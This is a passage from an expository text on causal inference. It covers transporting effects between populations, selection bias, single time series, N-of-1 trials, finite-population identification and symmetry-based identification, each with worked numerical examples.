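In both cases, though, the researcher assumes that nobody outside the household affects its members. Modelling spillovers replaces the assumption of no interference with an assumption about the form interference takes, and a wrong one can lead to large errors, as with the unrecorded links between groups. A model alone also can't predict what would happen if everybody were treated when the data come from a place where few people were. Flu risks in households where both partners are vaccinated have to be estimated from data on such households,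 or from a guess about how the two vaccinations combine.

In the case of Ian and Joey, the choice between the two models depends entirely on prior assumptions, because both give the two weeks of records the same probability. A Bayesian who starts with even odds between them still has even odds after seeing a million pairs of friends, and one who starts out thinking imitation is nine times as likely will go on thinking so. An experiment that restrained some Joeys at random would distinguish the models, and so would a record of who likes thrills.

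## Other populations, selected samples and single histories

Even a perfect trial without interference shows a treatment's effect only in the kind of people who took part. Patients elsewhere may be older or have different habits, so the people in the data and the people we want to treat may come from different distributions.

### Moving a result to another population

Suppose a treatment cuts the risk of a disease by 0.10 in young people and by 0.40 in old people. A trial in Los Angeles with equal numbers of both finds an average cut of 0.25. In a New York population that is 80% old, we should expect

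0.2 × 0.10 + 0.8 × 0.40 = 0.34

Demographers have reweighted figures like this for more than a century. Pearl and Bareinboim (2014), in *External Validity*, work out when reweighting is justified. They add a variable S, for the city, to the causal diagram that both cities share, and draw an arrow from S into every variable whose function or background factors might differ between the two. They call the result a selection diagram. In our example, the only arrow from S goes to age.

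Since S is now a variable like any other, the do-calculus applies to it. Let s* stand for New York and z for age. Treatment doesn't change anyone's age, so

P(y | do(x), s*) = Σ_z P(y | do(x), z, s*) P(z | s*)

Once we set the treatment, the only path from S to Y runs through age. Rule 1 therefore lets us drop s* from the first factor. Writing P* for probabilities in New York, we get

P*(y | do(x)) = Σ_z P(y | do(x), z) P*(z)

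The first factor comes from the trial in Los Angeles and the second from New York's records. The missing arrow from S to Y means that people of the same age respond alike in both cities. An arrow from S to treatment would not invalidate the formula, because randomisation in the trial removes any difference in how readily people seek treatment.

We can't reweight by just any trait that differs between the cities. Suppose the trial recorded language proficiency instead of age. In Los Angeles, 20% of young people and 80% of old people are proficient, so the treatment cuts risk by 0.34 among proficient people and by 0.16 among the rest. In New York, 70% of people are proficient, and reweighting gives 0.29. But proficiency has no effect on the disease, and the right answer depends on why the cities differ:

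| Why more New Yorkers are proficient | Share of New Yorkers who are old | True average cut in risk |
|---|---|---|
| Young people there learn the language earlier | 50% | 0.25 |
| The population is older | 83% | 0.35 |

Records of proficiency, treatment and disease fit both explanations, so researchers have to know which one is true.

The formula also changes if the trait lies between treatment and outcome. Suppose a drug brings cholesterol down to normal in 60% of the people who take it in the trial. Of these, 5% have a heart attack, compared with 15% of the others, so the overall rate on the drug is 9%. In New York, only 30% of those who take the drug reach normal cholesterol. If the cities differ only in how cholesterol responds, and nothing unrecorded affects both drug use and cholesterol, the rate on the drug in New York would be

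0.3 × 0.05 + 0.7 × 0.15 = 0.12

Here we weight by cholesterol among New Yorkers who take the drug, not by cholesterol in the whole city.

Reweighting sometimes fails. If the trial reported only the average cut of 0.25, the cut could be 0.10 in the young and 0.40 in the old, or the reverse. The first would give 0.34 in New York and the second 0.16. Reweighting also fails if S points to the outcome, for example because New York has a different strain of the disease. We would then have to rely on New York's own records, and if these are confounded, we couldn't determine the effect from them either. Bareinboim and Pearl proved in 2012 that an effect can be transported exactly when the do-calculus can rewrite it so that S appears only in terms without a do.

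Ignoring such differences can lead to the wrong treatment. Park and Lee (2025), in *On Transportability for Structural Causal Bandits*, describe a blood pressure drug that is the better choice in Houston and the worse one in Boston, because unrecorded factors such as diet differ. For example, if the drug harms everyone with a certain trait and helps everyone else, it helps 60% of people in a city where 40% have the trait and harms 70% in a city where 70% have it. Park and Lee (2026) use data from elsewhere to calculate a range for each action's average result in the new place, and these ranges can rule out some actions.

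We can also combine several sources to estimate an effect that none of them could give us alone. Suppose cholesterol responds to the drug in Chicago as it does in New York, and heart attacks depend on cholesterol and the drug in Los Angeles as they do in New York. If nothing unrecorded affects both cholesterol and heart attacks, we can estimate the drug's effect on heart attacks in New York. We take its effect on cholesterol from a trial in Chicago, and the way heart attacks depend on cholesterol and the drug from the trial in Los Angeles.

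### Who gets into the data

People in a single population can also have different chances of being in the data. Let S = 1 now mean that a person is in the dataset, so researchers see only P(· | S = 1).

Suppose a hospital treats half of 1,000 patients, chosen by coin toss, then sends everyone a survey. Of those who recovered, 90% reply, compared with 30% of those who did not.

| | Recovered | Not recovered | Replies, recovered | Replies, not recovered | Recovery rate among replies |
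|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Treated | 300 | 200 | 270 | 60 | 82% |
| Untreated | 200 | 300 | 180 | 90 | 67% |

The treatment raises recovery by 20 points, but the difference among people who replied is only 15. Assigning treatment by coin toss does not prevent this, because people decide whether to reply after they know whether they have recovered. *Causal Inference and Data Fusion in Econometrics* (2019) explains that if the outcome directly affects who gets into the data, no formula can recover the effect from the selected data alone without stronger assumptions about the functions in the model. If only the treatment affects who gets in, the recovery rates in the selected data are already correct.

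Outside data can sometimes correct selection bias. *Regression-Based Estimation of Causal Effects in the Presence of Selection Bias* (2025) defines a quantity as recoverable if we can express it in terms of the selected data and some unbiased outside data. Suppose the hospital's discharge records show that 500 of the 1,000 patients recovered, but not who got the treatment. Among patients with the same outcome, treated and untreated people are equally likely to reply. So the treated share is 60% among all 500 recovered patients, as it is among recovered respondents (270 of 450), and 40% among the 500 who did not recover, as it is among the other respondents (60 of 150). Of the treated patients, 300 therefore recovered and 200 did not, as in the table.

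If a trial recruited too many men, a researcher might correct its estimate with outside data from a census. *Recover Experimental Data with Selection Bias using Counterfactual Logic* (2025) gives this example and an algorithm that uses the causal diagram to find which outside data are needed. If the treatment's effect is 0.10 in men and 0.30 in women, the average effect in a trial with 80% men is 0.14, and reweighting to equal shares of men and women gives 0.20.

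Selection can also make unrelated things look related, as hospital admission did with flu and broken legs. *When Selection Meets Intervention* (Dai, Ng and colleagues, 2025) shows that the timing of the selection matters. In its example, people's scores for blood glucose and hearing are independent and spread evenly between 1 and 2, and both contribute to Alzheimer's disease. A study enrols only patients with the disease, whose two scores add up to at least 3, so anyone in the study with a glucose score of 1.25 must have a hearing score of at least 1.75.

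Suppose the doctors then give a random half of these patients a treatment that lowers the glucose score by 0.5 and has no effect on hearing. A treated patient whose glucose score is now 1.25 had a score of 1.75 before, so their hearing score could be as low as 1.25. The treatment doesn't change the overall distribution of hearing scores, but it does change the distribution among patients with a given glucose score. Researchers would normally expect this pattern if hearing affected glucose, because intervening on an effect changes its relationship to the cause but not the cause itself. A standard algorithm for learning causal diagrams would therefore wrongly draw an arrow from hearing to glucose.

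Adding S to the usual diagram, with arrows from glucose and hearing, doesn't solve the problem, because that diagram describes people who are treated before they enter the study. That order produces the opposite pattern, as *Characterization and Learning of Causal Graphs with Latent Confounders and Post-treatment Selection* (2025) notes. Dai and colleagues instead use a graph like a twin network, with one glucose variable for the actual world and another for the world without the treatment. Entry into the study depends on the second. So describing even ordinary trial data correctly can require a counterfactual variable.

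### One economy, one climate

Reweighting and repair both assume that there is a population, but an economy has only one history, and so does the climate. If a central bank decides each month whether to raise interest rates, it can take 2^12 = 4,096 different paths through a year, and we observe the results of one. *When do common time series estimands have nonparametric causal meaning?* (2019) defines a single unit's potential outcomes over time as one outcome for each path of treatments. It assumes that treatments after a given date don't affect the outcome on that date. This reduces the number of potential outcomes, but each one still occurs at most once.

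To learn from a single history, researchers usually assume that the same mechanism operates in every period. *Robust Estimation of Data-Dependent Causal Effects based on Observing a Single Time-Series* (2018) assumes that the distribution of each period's data depends on the recent past in the same way throughout. Each period then provides another observation of the mechanism, as each patient does in a trial.

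A mechanism can stay the same while the distribution of its outcomes changes. Rabel and Runge use the example of a random walk, in which a quantity changes each day by a random step. Suppose the steps are independent and have a standard deviation of 1. After n days, the quantity has a standard deviation of √n, so the recorded levels don't come from one fixed distribution. But 1,000 days provide 1,000 draws of the step, enough to estimate its average with a standard error of about 0.03. We can then predict tomorrow's level from today's, even after an intervention changes today's level, provided that the distribution of steps stays the same.

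If the intervention happens only once, we can't average over occasions with and without it. *Estimating the causal effect of an intervention in a time series setting* (2021) treats this as a problem of missing data. After a shop permanently cuts a price, we observe its sales at the new price but have to forecast what it would have sold at the old price from the earlier record. If the forecast for a week is 110 sales and the shop makes 130, the estimated effect is 20 sales. This estimate is wrong if something else that affects sales changed at the same time, such as a rival shop closing.

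### One patient who alternates treatments

With headaches, we can do better, because one person has many of them. Doctors call a trial in which a single patient alternates between treatments an N-of-1 trial. Piccininni, Stensrud and colleagues (2024), in *Causal inference for N-of-1 trials*, start with a simple model in which the outcome on day k is

Y_k = f(A_k, U, ε_k)

A_k is the treatment on that day, U is everything about the person that affects the outcome throughout the trial, and ε_k is the circumstances that affect it only on day k. The function is the same every day, the ε_k are independent draws from one distribution, and a treatment affects only the day on which the person takes it. The person's days are then i.i.d. apart from the treatment, and they take the place of the population.

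For example, a researcher might treat a person on days 1, 3, 4 and 6 of a six-day trial. The average on treated days minus the average on untreated days is an unbiased estimate of what Piccininni and colleagues call the U-CATE, the average effect for people with this person's U. They show that this doesn't require randomisation. In an ordinary trial, randomisation makes U similar in the treated and untreated groups, but here U is the same every day.

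A trend breaks the simple model. Suppose a patient's acne improves by 1 point a week whatever the treatment, and the treatment does nothing.

| Schedule, in weeks | Apparent effect |
|---|---|
| Off, on | 1 point |
| Off, on, off, on | 1 point |
| Off, on, on, off | 0 |

The last schedule works because the treated and untreated weeks have the same average date, so a steady trend cancels out, though one that speeds up or slows down would not.

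Carry-over is a form of interference in which treatment on earlier days, rather than treatment of neighbours, affects the outcome. Suppose a treatment improves the score by 2 points on the same day and by 1 point on the next. If the person takes it every other day, treated days are 2 points better than they would be with no treatment at all and untreated days are 1 point better, so the apparent effect is 1 point. Taking it every day would improve the score by 3 points. A researcher who knows that carry-over lasts one day can get the correct 3 by comparing week-long treated and untreated blocks and ignoring the first day of each.

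Researchers need outside knowledge to decide how long carry-over lasts. *Instrumental Variable Approach to Estimating Individual Causal Effects in N-of-1 Trials* (2023) studies whether alcohol triggers atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat. It assumes carry-over lasts at most one day because the body usually eliminates alcohol within 12 hours. The effects of other treatments depend on the whole history. *Randomization Inference When N Equals One* (2023) discusses models for these treatments. The models assume, for example, that past treatments add up in a fixed way.

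The result of an N-of-1 trial is still an average. Suppose someone treats 20 headaches with aspirin, and 16 go away within the hour, compared with 10 of 20 untreated headaches. Aspirin raises this person's chance of relief by 30 percentage points, which is a better guide to their next headache than an average over other people. But this result can't establish whether yesterday's headache, which went away after they took aspirin, would have gone away without it.

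Under Imbens and Rubin's rule, the same person on two days is two units, so the trial compared different headaches, each with its own ε. Nobody can go through yesterday's headache twice. Tian and Pearl's bounds apply with headaches as the units. Between 30% and 50% of this person's headaches go away with aspirin but would stay without it, and 80% in total go away with aspirin. The probability that yesterday's would have stayed without aspirin is therefore between 0.3/0.8 and 0.5/0.8, or 37.5% and 62.5%. Data on more headaches would make these limits more precise but would not close the gap between them. The answer would be exact only if ε never affected the outcome, as with a light switch.

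### Fixed units and random assignment

We can also estimate effects only for the units we have, without generalising. *Time series experiments and causal estimands* (2017) does this for a single unit over time. It assumes neither a larger population nor a mechanism that stays the same, and treatment assignment in each period is the only source of randomness. It estimates the average effect over the periods studied, so applying the result to later periods requires a further assumption.

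The same approach suits a study of all 50 American states, which are not a sample. In *Finite Population Identification and Design-Based Sensitivity Analysis*, Kline and Masten (2025) ask what such data can identify. They object to a definition economists often use informally, under which a randomised experiment identifies an effect if we could calculate it from the distribution of the data over every possible assignment. They point out that nobody can have such data, because we would have to see each unit both with and without the treatment, and so know both of its potential outcomes. By this definition, experiments would identify even the effect on each unit.

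Identification can be defined by the data that researchers actually have. The possible values of an effect are then all those consistent with the observed outcomes and the stated assumptions. In one example, there are six units whose outcomes must lie between 0 and 1. The three untreated units have outcomes of 0.1, 0 and 0.2, and the three treated units have 0.6, 0.9 and 0.8, so the difference in averages is 0.67. Filling in the six missing outcomes, one for each unit, with the most extreme values gives an average effect anywhere from −1/6 to 5/6.

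Random assignment does not narrow this range. In an infinite population, it guarantees that the treated and untreated groups have the same average potential outcomes. With six units, the three with the best prospects may all get the treatment by chance. In the example, the true effect is 0.55, and the difference in averages is larger because the treated units would do slightly better than the others with or without treatment.

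Large imbalances are unlikely, however, and Kline and Masten find a narrower range by assuming that, under each treatment, the averages of the missing and observed outcomes differ by at most K. With K = 0.2, the effect in the example must lie between 0.47 and 0.82. To choose K, they consider every possible way of filling in the missing outcomes and calculate how often random assignment would produce an imbalance of at most K in the least favourable case. If this happens at least 90% of the time, the resulting range contains the true average effect in at least 90% of random assignments. The method doesn't need a large sample and allows the effect to differ between units.

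The ranges can be wide. In one application with ten units, the 90% range runs from about −6 to 22, and the data support a non-negative effect only at the 65% level. Researchers can narrow the range if they assume that recorded traits predict the outcomes, because a visible imbalance in those traits then gives information about the hidden imbalance.

### Symmetries instead of samples

Pearl and Bareinboim handle two cities by adding a variable for the city, which makes the enlarged problem i.i.d. again. Rabel and Runge show how this can fail when data vary in more than one way. Suppose X affects Z and Z affects Y at many sites over many days. The mechanism for Z differs only between sites, and the mechanism for Y differs only between days. We want the effect of X on Y at one site on one day. If we add variables for site and day, the usual rules give P(y | x, site, day). This formula is valid,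 but the data contain exactly one observation for that site and day.

The data are nevertheless sufficient. With 40 sites and 365 days, we can learn how Z responds to X at this site from 365 observations, and how Y responds to Z on this day from 40. We then join the two steps:

P(y | do(x)) = Σ_z P(z | x, site) P(y | z, day)

Rabel and Runge use symmetries to make this kind of reasoning systematic. Moving between days is a symmetry for Z, and moving between sites is a symmetry for Y. I.i.d. data are the special case in which every mechanism stays the same under any reordering of the units.

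Their example is a production line that is due to get a new cooler. A robotic arm welds each workpiece, cools it and moves it on, and a sensor records the arm's temperature after each step. Engineers have the log of the running line and tests of the new cooler on a separate rig, including some in which they set the heater to a known temperature. They want to know how hot the arm will be after four rounds.

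Call the temperature at the end of the previous round y′, and the temperatures after welding, cooling and moving x, z and y. The log repeats every three readings, so each round is another observation of welding and moving. From it, the engineers can learn P(x | y′) and P(y | y′, x, z). They have to keep y′ and x in the second expression because of the weight of the workpiece, which nobody records. A heavy workpiece may make both welding and moving hotter, so an unusually hot weld also suggests a hotter move. From the rig, they learn P_new(z | do(x)), how the new cooler responds to a given temperature. One round of the upgraded line is then

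P_new(y | y′) = Σ_x Σ_z P(x | y′) P_new(z | do(x)) P(y | y′, x, z)

Applying the formula four times, with each result as the next y′, answers the question. Suppose that, on average, welding brings the arm to 50 degrees plus half its previous temperature, the new cooler halves the temperature, and moving adds 5 degrees. An arm that starts at 20 degrees would be at 35, 38.75, 39.7 and 39.9 degrees after successive rounds. With an old cooler that lowers the temperature by a fifth, it would be at about 74 degrees after four rounds.

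The calculation also assumes that the new cooler behaves on the line as it did on the rig. Rabel and Runge point out that this depends on what else affects the rig. If variations in the power supply affect the cooler, the results carry over as long as the factory uses the same supply. If room temperature matters, the engineers have to measure it in both places.

The do-calculus can't produce this answer, because each of its rules equates two probabilities from one diagram and one population, and the log, the rig and the upgraded line have different diagrams. The question is also about putting a new mechanism into a sequence of rounds, whereas an intervention in Pearl's sense sets a variable to a value. Identification usually starts from the distribution of all the recorded variables, but in general we can't start there, because Rabel and Runge's models contain each data point only once. We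 can learn each mechanism that repeats, or each group of mechanisms linked by hidden causes.

Rabel and Runge's method therefore first extracts whatever the symmetries allow from each dataset, then breaks the results into the smallest pieces it can and joins them into the system that the question describes. For i.i.d. data and do(x) interventions without conditioning, they prove that the method finds a formula whenever one exists. In other cases, its completeness depends on four conjectures. The method doesn't cover selection bias, and they leave counterfactual questions in general for later work.

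It also can't supply observations of conditions that never occurred. In our example, the old line settles at about 75 degrees at the end of each round and the upgraded one at 40. If the log begins after the arm has warmed up, it contains no rounds that start near 40 degrees, and the engineers would have to guess how welding and moving behave at those temperatures. Rabel and Runge suggest predicting fewer rounds in such cases, or using the partial results to choose a few new experiments.
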